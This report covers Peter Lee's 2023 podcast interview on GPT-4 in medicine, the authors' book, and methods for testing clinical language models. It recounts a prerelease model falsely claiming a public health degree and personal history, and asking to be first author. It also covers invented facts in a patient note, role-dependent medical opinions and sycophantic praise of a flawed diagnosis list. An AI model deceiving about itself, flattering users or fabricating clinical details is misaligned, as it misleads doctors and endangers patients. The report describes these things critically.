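# Peter Lee on GPT-4 in medicine: the NEJM AI Grand Rounds interview of March 2023

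## What was the interview, and how did Lee come to work on medical AI?

NEJM Group, the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, produces *NEJM AI Grand Rounds*, a podcast about artificial intelligence in medicine. On 29 March 2023 the podcast ran a 76-minute interview with Peter Lee, the computer scientist who then headed Microsoft Research and its nine laboratories around the world. Two weeks earlier the AI company OpenAI, in which Microsoft was a major investor, had released its language model GPT-4. Lee had known the model in secret since the previous summer. According to its description, *The GPT-4 Episode* (NEJM AI Grand Rounds, 2023) covers Microsoft's interest in health care, the origins of its partnership with OpenAI, and how language models might change medicine.

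Lee is the fourth guest in the listing for NEJM Group's *NEJM AI Grand Rounds*. The series was less than four months old, with a trailer dated 5 December 2022 and a first interview ten days later. The earlier guests were Euan Ashley, who works on genomes and the heart, Pranav Rajpurkar, who built AI models for radiology, and Lily Peng, who led work on detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Much of that work used AI systems built for a single medical task, but Lee came to discuss GPT-4, which was not built for medicine.

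Both hosts were assistant professors at Harvard. Arjun "Raj" Manrai, in the Department of Biomedical Informatics at Harvard Medical School, worked on statistical and machine-learning approaches to medical decisions. Andrew Beam worked in epidemiology at the School of Public Health and held a second appointment in Manrai's department. Beam's biography in the listing calls him a "longtime AI optimist". In the trailer, Manrai hoped for AI-enabled medicine based on strong clinical evidence. The text of the official transcript could not be found for this report, so Lee's words here come from his other talks, each with its date.

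### Language models and GPT-4

A large language model is an AI system that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist of Stanford Health Care, explained this on NEJM AI Grand Rounds (2024) by imagining a world with only two sentences, "Where are we going?" and "Where are we at?" In that world, the chance that "going" follows "where are we" is one in two. A large language model learns such probabilities from billions of documents. To write, it picks a likely next word (strictly, a piece of a word), adds it to the text and repeats the step. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it.

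The basic procedure does not check sentences against the facts, so a model can produce a false statement that sounds as fluent and confident as a true one. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination.

GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest and strongest model when the episode appeared. The public had met its predecessor in late 2022 through ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat service. GPT-4's generality was new to medicine. *Benefits, Limits, and Risks of GPT-4 as an AI Chatbot for Medicine* (Lee, Bubeck and Petro, 2023) begins with the uses that AI already had there: analysing images, detecting drug interactions, identifying high-risk patients and coding medical notes. Each of those is a separate tool, whereas GPT-4 could attempt many kinds of written work on request, from a billing form to an explanation of a diagnosis. OpenAI had not disclosed what text it was trained on, so a doctor using it could not know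 which medical sources that text included.

### From compilers to health care

Lee started out in compiler design, which deals with translating the programs people write into instructions a machine can run, rather than in medicine or AI. He said so on a Microsoft Research podcast (2023) released the day after the Grand Rounds episode. That spring, at a book talk at Harvard's Countway Library, the moderator credited him with several decades of AI research at Carnegie Mellon University, but Lee's own description is probably more accurate. According to Microsoft's official biography, he was at Carnegie Mellon from 1987 to 2010, as a professor and as head of the computer science department.

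He then set up a new technology office at DARPA, the US defence research agency. The office built up capabilities in machine learning, data science and computational social science. In March 2020 he described the move from university research on a podcast from Microsoft Research (2020). He said that universities organise research by discipline, while DARPA organises it by mission. A university's computer vision group will still be doing computer vision in fifty years, and that stability lets people take big risks. A mission lets researchers check at any moment how close they are to the goal. Lee's example was removing the language barrier for everyone on the internet. But missions come and go, so the people working on them have less stability.

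Lee joined Microsoft in 2010 and brought the mission idea with him. He thought Microsoft Research already had some of both styles, but that the balance was slightly off. When Satya Nadella became chief executive in 2014, he and the research executive Harry Shum pushed Lee to go further, which led to a group named NExT. It formed teams around missions and tried to turn research ideas into new lines of business. Lee said a request to do the same for health care came three years later. That puts the start of the health care work at about 2017, which fits his 2020 remark that he had spent three or four years immersed in the field.

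Lee did not ask for the job. He joked that Nadella had forced him into it, and that "growth mindset", a favourite phrase of Nadella's, was a euphemism for the dread you feel when someone moves you off work that is going well. The assignment also confused him, because Microsoft already did a great deal of business in health care and he did not see why it would give the subject to what he called a "research-y" organisation. The company had contracts with almost 169,000 health organisations, from a one-nurse clinic in Nairobi to the very large American provider Kaiser Permanente. In an earlier interview with Xconomy, Lee had said that nearly all electronic health record systems ran on Microsoft's database software.

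Lee said Nadella wanted somebody to think about the future of the business rather than run the present one. The HITECH Act, a 2009 US law, had pushed hospitals to digitise their records. By Lee's figures, the share in digital form rose from about 15% to over 98% in ten years. The records were in thousands of incompatible formats, and health organisations were beginning to move them to cloud services, which Microsoft sells. Lee's team put much of its effort into FHIR, a common standard for health data. He called this kind of work the least sexy topic in the field and the most important to his team.

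Lee said that computer scientists new to medicine wanted to start with diagnosis and treatment, which were not Microsoft businesses. Paperwork was more promising. He said that an American primary care doctor spent almost twice as long on documentation as on patients, and that doctors finished their notes in bed, in what they called "pajama time". He also cited estimates that the US health system wasted about a trillion dollars a year. Microsoft's commercial interest in a machine that reads and writes medical prose follows quite directly from these problems, and Lee had explained it three years before GPT-4 was released to the public.

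One project from that period shows how much engineering such a machine required before large language models were good enough. Patients and doctors looking for an experimental treatment had to search a government registry of clinical trials, where typing "breast cancer" returned hundreds of technical documents. Lee's colleagues used machine reading to turn the documents into a knowledge graph, a structured map of facts and how they connect, and then built a single-subject chatbot on top of it.

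In March 2023, the month of the Grand Rounds interview, Lee told the Microsoft Research podcast that he had watched five fields of computer science succeed so completely that they stopped being research. One was 3D graphics, which had one of the first three groups at Microsoft Research in 1991. By 2023 neither that laboratory nor Carnegie Mellon still worked on it, because the results were in everyone's phone. Compilers, his own subject, had followed the same course, and he believed language models were in the middle of that change. The pattern is plausible for software, but it does not show whether hospitals will adopt a technology, as Lee acknowledged. He said technologists and doctors had impressed each other before, and the hard part had always been fitting the tool into clinical work.

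Lee is now President of Microsoft Science, where his job is to use AI to speed up discovery in the physical, biological and medical sciences. He was still head of Microsoft Research on 3 December 2025 (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft research chief on the importance of self-disruption*) and had his new title by 10 March 2026 (Lifers with Christina Farr, 2026, *President of Microsoft Science saw ChatGPT coming*).

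### How Microsoft came to OpenAI

The partnership began amid considerable doubt inside Microsoft. In early 2018 OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory that rented Microsoft's computers at a discount and wanted more computing power. Emails that PC Gamer reported show that the Xbox games division was interested in OpenAI's methods, but not enough to cover another $35–50 million in computing credits. Nadella wrote on 10 January 2018 that OpenAI was pushing AI harder than anyone in Microsoft's circle, but that Microsoft was only renting out hardware and learning nothing from it. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical" that any breakthrough towards human-level AI was near, and could not see what Microsoft would get for the money.

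About a year later, in 2019, Scott sounded different. He sent Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, and Bill Gates a four-page email saying he was "very, very worried" about competitors' progress (Confino, 2024). OpenAI needed money at the time. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a for-profit arm in March 2019 to bring in outside capital, and Microsoft invested in July (Fortune, 2019). The companies put the investment at $1 billion. Some observers were baffled. The computer scientist Benjamin Recht pointed out that Microsoft already owned one of the most respected private research institutions in the world, the one Lee would later run.

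The emails suggest that Scott, at least, supported the deal more from fear of falling behind than from foresight about language models. The deal looks better in hindsight, and the 2026 *Lifers* interview included a segment on why Microsoft invested when the research community ridiculed the idea.

Lee's recorded doubts came later and concerned the model, not the investment. At Countway Library he said that Scott and Altman told him about the project at the end of the summer of 2022, when the model was still code-named Davinci3, and asked him what it would mean for health care. He began with "incredible skepticism". This account is consistent with the companies' own chronology. Microsoft announced a third, multibillion-dollar investment on 23 January 2023 and dated the earlier ones to 2019 and 2021, so Lee learned of the model between the second and the third. His first-hand account of GPT-4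 therefore starts three years after the partnership did.

### The ties a listener should know about

Lee had an interest in GPT-4's success. His employer had a large stake in OpenAI, and he and his colleagues were helping to build GPT-4 into Microsoft's products. He was open about the business side, and on 30 March he described back-office work in health care as "bread and butter" for Microsoft. His interest doesn't make his account of GPT-4 wrong, but listeners mostly had to take his word on the early tests, because he had had the model for more than half a year and the public for two weeks. His interest also gives some extra weight to remarks that went against it. On 30 March he also said that nobody yet knew whether GPT-4 would make the difference in health care, and that earlier technologies had disappointed "over and over again".

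Lee was personally connected to the hosts through Isaac "Zak" Kohane, a paediatric endocrinologist and AI researcher. Lee, Kohane and the journalist Carey Goldberg had written a book about GPT-4 that was weeks from publication. Kohane founded and headed the Harvard department where Manrai had his post and Beam his second appointment. He was also editor-in-chief of *NEJM AI*, the new journal that NEJM Group was preparing alongside the podcast. The hosts acknowledged their connection to him in a later episode, *Medicine as a Knowledge Processing Discipline with Dr. Zak Kohane*, in which Manrai introduced him as "our editor-in-chief" and said that both hosts had known him for a long time.

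Both interviewers were junior professors, and Lee's coauthor, Kohane, was senior to them at the university and at the journal. That made a friendly conversation more likely, but it isn't evidence that they held back questions, and people in a field this small tend to know each other. Lee's article on GPT-4 appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* the day after the episode, in a series for which Kohane was a guest editor, and the book followed in April. The podcast, the article and the book all came from the same circle of people, so an opinion that appears in all three shouldn't be counted as three independent opinions.

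*The AI Revolution in Medicine*, by Lee, Goldberg and Kohane, has its own links to the companies, including a foreword by Altman and an endorsement by Bill Gates, Microsoft's cofounder. In assurances that covered only the book, Goldberg said at Countway Library that Microsoft had no editorial control over the text, and Lee said that the company's public relations staff hated the idea of it. Lee had also worried that readers would take the book for a sales pitch, which was one reason to bring in a journalist.

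In the May 2024 episode with Shah, the hosts thanked Microsoft, Viz.ai, Lyric and Elevance Health for their support. They credited the same four companies in the April 2024 episode with the computer scientist Daphne Koller, the earliest such credit found so far. The page for Lee's episode lists no sponsor, but neither does the general listing for the series, and the 2024 credits were spoken on air, so it is unclear whether Microsoft was already paying in March 2023. If it was, Lee's employer was helping to fund the programme that interviewed him, and listeners should have been told at the time. If the money came later, it cannot have influenced the interview, though it is still relevant to the podcast's later episodes on Microsoft and OpenAI.

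## What did Lee find in GPT-4 before its release, and why did he write a book about it?

### The briefing and the "nine stages"

At Countway Library, Lee said that Kevin Scott and Sam Altman had pulled him "into the tent", Microsoft slang for letting someone in on a secret project, in this case Davinci3. In March 2025, in *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, he said that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had presented the model and made claims about what it could do. He did not list the claims and recalled only that he thought they couldn't be true. The two accounts may describe different meetings.

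He jokes that people who meet such a system go through "nine stages of AI grief", a play on the five stages of grief. In 2025 he named seven. He was sceptical at first, then annoyed when colleagues at Microsoft Research began to show amazement, because he thought the technology was duping them. He grew concerned, and a little frustrated, when it became clear that Microsoft was about to bet heavily on something he didn't believe in. He felt amazement only when he tried the model himself. That led to what he calls intensity, a period of lost sleep and constant experiments, and then to chagrin at how hard the technology is to harness in real life. The last stage is enlightenment, by which he means accepting that the world has changed and getting down to work. Counting frustration separately from concern, and adding the joy he mentioned at Countway Library, would make nine, though he didn't list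 them that way in either talk.

The stages describe Lee's change of mind well enough, but they are a poor guide to who is right. Because the sequence ends in acceptance, anyone who is still sceptical seems not to have got far enough. It is more informative that other people's enthusiasm only irritated Lee, and that he came round after using the model.

### What Lee tried

In *First Contact*, the book's opening chapter, Lee wrote that he used GPT-4 every day before its release, in thousands of chat sessions. He described himself as "no hype-monger" and called systems like GPT-4 possibly the most important technological advance of his lifetime.

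Some of the examples Lee published are modest, and he didn't single out one test that convinced him. In one example he asked what metformin was, then whether anyone with type 2 diabetes could take "it", then what other options there were. GPT-4 kept track of the subject throughout, even when the question no longer mentioned the drug. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa usually lost track in conversations like this.

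Lee then asked Davinci3, the early version of GPT-4, how it had learned so much about metformin. It replied that it had a master's degree in public health, had volunteered with diabetes charities and had a family history of diabetes. When Lee objected, it said it had been "just messing around, trying to sound impressive". The released GPT-4 instead gave a sober account of its training data.

Lee then pasted the bad conversation into a second session of GPT-4 and asked it to look for errors. GPT-4 replied that chatbots have no education or personal experience. Lee took this as a sign that it could check both its own work and people's. But a chatbot's claim to have a master's degree is an easy error to catch, and a wrong dose in an otherwise sensible paragraph would be a better test.

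As a computer scientist, Lee was more troubled that GPT-4 showed abilities he thought were impossible for a transformer, the type of neural network it is built on. At Countway Library he listed reasoning about causes, reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, making suitable decisions in morally charged situations, and planning that requires common sense about the physical world. He said the model might manage these only 90% of the time, but that "provably" it should not manage them at all. That can't be quite right, because any proof that a model can't do something it does must rest on an assumption the model doesn't meet, or concern a stricter ability than the one it showed. Lee had been more careful in the book, where he wrote that nobody had yet settled whether GPT-4 could reason about causes.

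### The scolding

The book opens with an exchange from the autumn of 2022. Kohane had written a magazine article about the emotional burden of caring for his 90-year-old mother and his use of machine learning to help. She had congestive heart failure and needed to watch her weight for signs of fluid buildup. The article touched Lee, whose father was 89 and seriously ill in Southern California. Lee lived far away in the Pacific Northwest and felt guilty about it. He wondered whether an AI could one day pretend to be him, so that his father would always have someone to talk to, and whether it could preserve something of his father after his death.

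So Lee gave GPT-4 Kohane's article and proposed a role-play in which the model would pretend to be Kohane and Lee would pretend to be Kohane's mother, to see whether they could hold a conversation as mother and son. GPT-4 refused. Lee paraphrased its reply as saying that the idea was wrong and risky because Kohane's mother might need the real Zak, and he quoted one line word for word: "I think that Zak and his mother deserve better than that."

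The reply startled him. In the book he wrote that GPT-4 is not a person but "can feel empathetic", and that its scoldings challenged him to be a better person. He later said that the exchange had widened the book's subject from diagnosis and paperwork to what it means for people to take care of each other. Kohane was less impressed by the empathy. On Microsoft's podcast in May 2025, he recalled telling Lee what he had learned in medical school, that some of the most popular doctors are popular because they are empathic, and are not necessarily the best.

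Lee hadn't asked for moral advice, yet the reply addressed the particular people in the article and what could go wrong for them. This doesn't show that the model cared about Kohane's mother or understood what a mother is. It was trained on vast amounts of text and could have drawn on the many things people have written about machines that pose as humans. OpenAI was also still training it in how to respond to requests, which may also have shaped the reply. It would have been more informative to repeat the request several times to see whether the model always refused, and to test whether it still refused if the mother asked for the role-play herself. Lee reported no such tests.

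Kohane and several colleagues later ran a similar test on a medical question. They described a fairly short boy whose growth hormone levels were low but not zero. When they told GPT-4 that it was a paediatric endocrinologist, it made a good case for giving him growth hormone. In a separate session, they told it that it worked for the insurance company, and it made a better case against. Kohane tended to agree with the second answer, but either one would have looked like a considered medical opinion on its own.

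The scolding manner did not last, either. In October or November 2022, Lee asked Davinci3 whether the first research paper about it should be a single page, like Watson and Crick's paper on DNA. The reply included a request to be a coauthor and, when he pressed, first author. By the spring of 2023 the same question brought only a very polite answer, because OpenAI had trained the model to be less argumentative. Lee thought the change made it safer for medicine. Kohane missed the old version, which had once argued with him over a diagnosis until they agreed that his explanation was more probable. He said in 2025 that the arguing had made him trust it more. If further training could remove the trait within months, the scolding is better evidence about a stage of training than about the model's underlying character.

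Lee did not claim to have solved the question of understanding. He gave it a chapter of its own, probably the book's longest, and ended up comparing it to the puzzle of how our own brains work. He denied that the system was alive, sentient or truly intelligent. But he also disagreed with people on social media who liked to catch the model out at chess and declare it stupid, saying he could trip up any person in the room in a similar way.

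### How Kohane and Goldberg joined

By that autumn Lee knew he was out of his depth in medicine, and Kohane was the first person he called. Kohane had done his doctorate on artificial intelligence in the 1980s, among famous professors who promised to change everything. He respected Lee as level-headed, but Lee was now telling him that something they had both thought was 30 years away had arrived. Kohane insisted on seeing it.

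He tried it on a case of his own, a newborn with ambiguous genitalia, and the model went through the investigation with him from imaging to a molecular diagnosis. In another test he described an unusual patient and ten mutated genes, and asked which gene was responsible. He said at Countway Library that laboratory work had since pointed to the gene the model picked, though he had not published the result. These tests were harder than a chat about metformin, and a specialist judged them, but they cover only a handful of cases that he chose himself.

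Kohane then called Carey Goldberg at seven one morning, beside himself. She had known him for about 25 years as the man who debunked scientific hype for her, so she took the call as a sign that something serious was going on. She had just left her job as Boston bureau chief of Bloomberg News. Lee and Kohane both doubted they could write for ordinary readers, and she cut whole pages of their drafts and told them to "dare to be sexy". She also wrote from the patient's point of view. For some time the two men had access to Davinci3 and she did not. She remembered that she understood its known errors and was mainly impatient to use it anyway.

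Lee gave two accounts of how the book began. In 2023 he said that the authors were already writing when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and that its release made the work urgent and ruined their December holidays. In 2025 he gave more weight to an email he received three or four days after the release, in which the head of a clinic happily reported that the receptionist was using ChatGPT to write after-visit notes for patients. He admitted that he couldn't remember the timing, so the earlier account is probably more reliable. In both accounts, clinics were going to use these systems whether or not anyone had thought it through, and the authors wanted doctors to take charge of whether, when and how to use them.

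### What the book argues

*The AI Revolution in Medicine* argues for a partnership between people and machines, which Kohane calls "symbiotic medicine". Lee predicted in the first chapter that care without GPT-4 might soon feel substandard. He also wrote that GPT-4 was both smarter and dumber than anyone the reader had met. The authors' rule for handling this is "Trust but Verify", the title of their fourth chapter.

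In a chapter called "The Ultimate Paperwork Shredder," Lee and colleagues proposed that GPT-4 could replace the paper intake form, help write visit notes and assist with the business side of care. They thought the back office was a great place to start. Lee later conceded that this was not a very risky prediction, since many clinics already employed human scribes and some companies ran phone banks of scribes in India.

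Lee and his co-authors also thought GPT-4 could catch human mistakes, including errors in medication doses. Kohane gave a striking example on Microsoft's podcast in August 2025, from the time when they were writing the book. Atul Butte, a prominent medical researcher and former student of his, had been diagnosed with a rare tumour. Kohane entered the diagnosis and the tumour's mutations into GPT-4 and asked about treatment. The reply cast doubt on the diagnosis because the mutations were not typical of that tumour. The diagnosis was wrong, and Butte's doctors changed both it and the treatment. However, nobody was counting how often such queries led nowhere or misled someone.

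Goldberg cared most about patients using AI themselves. The book has a chapter called "The AI-Augmented Patient", and the authors reported Greg Moore's argument that half the planet has no health care while most people have a mobile phone. Kohane came to the subject because he worried about how much doctors varied in quality, even within Harvard's own hospitals. Once ChatGPT was out, he concluded that patients would use such tools whatever the profession decided.

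### The authors' verdict in 2025

Two years later, Lee found the thought of a second edition too painful and proposed a podcast instead. Microsoft Research's *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited* (2025) has eleven numbered episodes, and in two of them, on 15 May and 21 August, the three authors assessed their own predictions. Lee's employer made the podcast, but the authors were fairly hard on themselves.

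AI note-taking came sooner than they expected. The software listens to a visit and drafts the note. Kohane said he had not seen doctors adopt any technology faster, although insurers paid hospitals nothing extra for using it. Lee had argued inside Microsoft against making such a product, partly because he didn't think health systems would pay for one, and he said he had turned out to be wrong. It is less clear whether the software reduced paperwork. Kohane said that trials had shown no time savings, perhaps because doctors who know they are being observed check every line, but Goldberg had heard from quite a few doctors that they did less paperwork at home in the evening. For Kohane, the attraction was that doctors could look at their patients again instead of at a screen.

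Lee told a story about a skin growth that a dermatologist had frozen off his cheek. The human scribe wrote that the growth had stopped him from wearing a COVID mask safely, which qualified the treatment for full reimbursement. Nobody in the room had discussed masks. Lee suspected an AI scribe would not have added that claim. Kohane agreed for now, but expected hospitals that were losing money to want an AI scribe that would.

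Error-checking came later than the authors had hoped, and Lee had expected to see much more of it by 2025. Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist at Stanford, had noticed a wrong Tylenol dose in an after-visit summary, and when she gave the document to ChatGPT, it found the mistake too.

Goldberg and Kohane disagreed about how much patients were using AI. Goldberg called patients' use her greatest frustration, because she knew of no service that let people load their whole medical record and question it without worrying about privacy, and she saw little use in poor countries. Kohane replied that people with an actual health problem were now using AI routinely, often because they faced a six-month wait for a doctor. The available figures are rough. In August 2025 Goldberg cited a figure from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, of 50 million medical queries a day to Copilot, Microsoft's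 chatbot, and Bing, its search engine. This supports Kohane's view that use is widespread, but it measures queries rather than people and combines chatbot conversations with web searches. For hospitals, Seth Hain of Epic, a large maker of health record software, said that more than 100 AI integrations were under way in its system, but that figure doesn't show how many doctors used them.

They completely missed sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter and agree with its user. Lee found this omission almost comic in a book that starts with a scolding. They also did not foresee how well models would handle images. Lee thought they had underplayed bias, though Kohane objected that he could measure and partly correct bias in an AI but not in 100,000 doctors.

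A larger gap was the health system. Lee said they had been "maybe even fixated" on the individual doctor, nurse or patient and had not considered the care team. He said they also hadn't thought much about whether AI might undo the division of medicine into specialties. Kohane said he would be surprised if AI had yet measurably improved quality across a whole health system.

The evidence that fit least well with the book's idea of partnership came from a guest, Sébastien Bubeck, a former colleague of Lee's who had moved to OpenAI. He described a study in which doctors alone got about 75% of cases right, ChatGPT alone got 90%, and doctors using ChatGPT got 80%. Lee thought there was something profound in this but couldn't decide what. Kohane's explanation was that giving the model the full context of a case takes a lot of effort and interrupts a doctor's train of thought, so the tool would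 need to follow the whole conversation and step in by itself. Goldberg wanted to know more about how the researchers had run the study.

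## How did Lee think a language model should be tested for clinical use?

Lee acknowledged that he had no finished method for testing GPT-4. In their New England Journal report, Lee and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet settled what counts as acceptable performance for a general AI system. Earlier medical AI was easier to judge because each system had "a precisely defined operating envelope". If a program looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, testers can give it X-rays with known answers and count its mistakes. But no single set of test cases covers everything a doctor might ask of GPT-4.

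GPT-4 also gave different answers to the same question. For this reason, Lee and colleagues mostly printed "first-shot" replies in their book. Lee compared rerunning a prompt and picking the nicest answer to giving a job candidate several chances to get a question right. The model was changing too. Lee and his coauthors ran the journal's examples in December 2022. When they reran them on the version released in March, the two invented statements they had highlighted were gone. They warned that later versions could also get worse, so a test result applies only to the version tested.

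### The clinical trial and the medical student

Lee left the comparison of testing methods to Kohane, who wrote the book's fourth chapter. The two obvious models in medicine are drug trials and the training of doctors. Kohane explained his doubts about both in a spring 2023 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, *The AI Revolution in Medicine with Dr. Isaac Kohane*.

A trial works well for an AI that does one task. Researchers choose a group of patients, such as people with a cough, decide beforehand what counts as success, and compare patients with and without the tool. Kohane thought this wouldn't work for GPT-4 as a general problem solver. A conversation that starts with a cough could lead to any disease, so the trial would have to cover all of them and enrol thousands or hundreds of thousands of patients. A result from Boston might not hold in a country with almost no primary care. In early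 2020, models that predicted which COVID patients would die had performed very differently in hospitals a few hundred miles apart. GPT-4 had also changed between October, when he had used an earlier version, and April 2023.

His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, suggested giving the system to one population, withholding it from another and comparing their health after a few years. Kohane replied that people in the second group would use GPT-4 anyway, and that any difference in health might come from differences between the two health systems. The usual way to deal with differences between systems is to randomise many doctors or clinics instead. Use of GPT-4 in the second group is harder to prevent, but it would tend to hide an effect rather than create one. Kohane's objections show that a trial would be expensive and its result would apply only locally, but that result would still be much better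 than none.

The other approach treats the AI like a medical student. Like the AI, doctors do many different tasks, and nobody runs a trial of each graduate. Schools instead rely on courses, supervised work with patients and the three-step United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). According to the fourth chapter, GPT-4 answered more than 90% of licensing questions correctly. The chapter follows this with a question: "Does that provide any level of comfort in using GPT-4 in medicine?"

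Kohane was impressed by the score but didn't think it was enough. When examiners test people, they sample their knowledge and take a lot of other things for granted. He gave the example of a cancer patient with a wedding to attend in six months, who might care more about being well that day than about a better chance of living another year. The same score is weaker evidence for GPT-4 because examiners can't assume it will understand this, as they can with a human candidate.

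The questions also supply facts that a doctor would have to gather from a real patient. In the one that Lee and colleagues printed, a 12-year-old girl has swollen legs and blood in her urine, and had a sore throat a week earlier. GPT-4 chose the correct laboratory test from five options and explained that a streptococcal infection had probably inflamed her kidneys. The question mentioned the sore throat, which a worried parent might not think to bring up. Sample exam questions also circulate online, and GPT-4 learned from the open internet, so it may have seen some of them in training. The article does not give the number of questions behind the 90% figure or describe any check for whether GPT-4 had already seen them.

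Lee later came to see the USMLE as a poor choice of test. He discussed it with Morgan Cheatham and Chen in *Navigating medical education in the era of generative AI*, a 2025 episode of his Microsoft podcast. Cheatham, a young doctor and investor, had co-written the first paper to show that ChatGPT could pass the exam. He called it both the best and the worst paper he had worked on, because the field then spent months treating the exam as the right benchmark. Lee admitted that the exam was also the first thing he had tried on GPT-4 and said, "in retrospect, I feel silly about that." He was probably too hard on himself. The exam was a reasonable first filter, because a system that failed it would have been a poor candidate for clinical work.

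Since neither model was enough, Kohane turned to a partnership between doctors and GPT-4. During his training, young doctors met after clinic to go over the day's patients, and a colleague would sometimes point out something they had missed. He wanted GPT-4 to take that colleague's role, with the doctor judging its suggestions. But this approach uses a system that nobody has fully tested, and it depends on doctors noticing when the system is wrong.

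### The note about Meg

The longest example in the journal report shows how hard that can be. In a transcript from a public dataset, a clinician sees Meg, a 20-year-old runner who appears to have an eating disorder. The clinician weighs her facing away from the scale and doesn't say the number aloud. The prerelease GPT-4 turned the transcript into a medical note that gave her body-mass index as 14.8. The index is calculated from height and weight, and the transcript contains her height (5'5") but not her weight, so GPT-4 had made the figure up. As Lee pointed out in the book, it would correspond to about 89 pounds, which is plausible, and that makes the error easy to miss.

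Lee and colleagues then opened a separate session, pasted in the transcript and the note, and asked GPT-4 to list any facts in the note that were not in the transcript. It listed the body-mass index, the vaguely described signs of malnutrition and heart trouble, and the unspecified blood tests. They wrote that GPT-4 had spotted the hallucination, which is generous. It flagged the body-mass index as missing from the transcript, but treated the figure as real and advised crediting it to the clinician's measurement or estimate.

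The clinician then supplied a weight of 87 pounds and details of the blood test, and GPT-4 revised the note. The authors described the result as corrected, but a comparison with the transcript turns up several remaining problems:

- The body-mass index is still 14.8. At 87 pounds it should be about 14.5, so GPT-4 attached the real weight to its invented result.
- GPT-4 wrote that the clinician had discussed possible hospitalisation with Meg and her mother. That conversation isn't in the transcript, where the clinician is still asking to bring the mother in.
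- It added that the blood count was to assess "her anemia", though nobody had said she was anaemic. This error is new in the revision.
- It wrote that Meg "denies feeling suicidal". The clinician did ask, but Meg replied that she was busy and not concerned about happiness. She never answered the question.

The last error matters most. The difference between 14.5 and 14.8 would hardly change her treatment, but another doctor could read the note and believe that somebody had asked about suicide and got a clear no. The newer version of GPT-4 made the same mistake in its note on the same visit, which includes the words "not suicidal" in the book by Lee and colleagues. Lee wrote that this note looked fine, "and indeed it is". In the next sentence he asked how anyone could tell without reviewing it really carefully.

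### Can one model check another?

Lee wanted to add an "AI verifier" to check the work of the doctor, the patient and the AI assistant. He still wanted people to review whatever GPT-4 produced. The check had to run in a new session because he had noticed that GPT-4 had trouble admitting a mistake in the session where it had made it. This is probably because defending a confident claim is a natural way to continue a session that already contains one. A new session avoids that problem, but it can still repeat errors learned in training because it runs the same model.

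To use made-up numbers, suppose a model puts a serious error into 50 of every 1,000 notes. If the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the model's and it misses one error in ten, five bad notes get through. If the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the model and misses eight in ten, 40 get through, and the doctor may read them less carefully because they have passed a check.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors. The study did not test the models on medical notes, but its results are a reason to doubt that a hospital would get an independent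 opinion by buying a second model.

Checking is easier when the text contains all the evidence. A model can compare a note with a transcript line by line, although Meg's case shows that it can still miss things. Sébastien Bubeck, a co-author of the journal report, went further on the Microsoft Research podcast in 2025, saying that hallucinations were solved in such closed systems, though not in general.

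The journal report's third example is an open question of the kind one doctor might informally ask another. A clinician describes a patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease, who is breathless, tired and turning blue but isn't coughing up sputum. GPT-4 sensibly warned that this could be a severe flare-up needing urgent care. It also advised giving oxygen to keep saturation at 90% or more, without naming an upper limit. Guidelines for COPD usually recommend a range of 88–92%, because too much oxygen can cause a dangerous build-up of carbon dioxide in these patients. The report does not discuss the omission. A second session checking this advice would have had no transcript to compare it with, so it would have had to supply the upper limit itself.

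By 2025 Lee had a better way to test a model as a checker, and he said it was the first test he gave any new model. He describes an imaginary patient, with examination findings and perhaps some laboratory results, and proposes a ranked list of possible diagnoses that includes one textbook error and leaves out something important. He then checks whether the model understands the case, finds the mistakes, and is willing to tell him he is wrong. He said that all the good models understood the case, but that telling him he was wrong still seemed really hard for them. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the company soon withdrew, praised his list for its creativity. Because Lee plants the errors himself, he knows what the model should find, which is an advantage over asking it to look for mistakes in general. But he didn't say how often models passed, and a proper version would need many cases,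 including some without errors to catch false alarms.

### What later studies found

Researchers have since built broader tests than the licensing exam. *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei, Hicks and colleagues, 2025), developed for OpenAI, uses 5,000 realistic health conversations. Together, 262 physicians wrote criteria for a good reply to each, such as asking about a missing symptom or sending someone to emergency care. GPT-4o scored 32% and the newer o3 scored 60%. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 46% on the hardest 1,000 conversations, where o3 had scored 32%. Lee welcomed HealthBench because it tests tasks that come up every day in health care.

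HealthBench also uses an AI verifier, a language model that marks the answers. Its marks agreed with physicians' judgments about as well as physicians agreed with each other. Physicians could improve on replies from OpenAI's September 2024 models but not on those from April 2025, which challenges Lee's view that people must always review the output. However, the test covered only written replies, and nobody needed to examine a patient.

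*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani, Kelly and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft's own researchers, replaced the tidy exam question with 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with most of the facts hidden at first. The doctor or AI system starts with a short description, has to ask for each further finding, and is charged for the tests it orders. On its own, o3 diagnosed about 79% of the cases correctly, while the 21 practising doctors in the study averaged 20%. The researchers also had o3 play a panel of doctors, one of whom challenges the leading diagnosis. The panel cut the average cost of tests from about $7,850 to $2,400 at similar accuracy, and a more expensive setup reached 85.5%.

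This supports Lee's belief that general models can reason through a case. It also gives some support to having a model criticise its own work, although the gain at the cheaper setting was mostly in cost. The comparison with doctors is less fair than it looks, because the doctors were generalists working on cases that the journal had published for being unusual, and they couldn't consult colleagues, books or search engines. The study also included no healthy patients, so it couldn't show how often the AI would find a disease that wasn't there.

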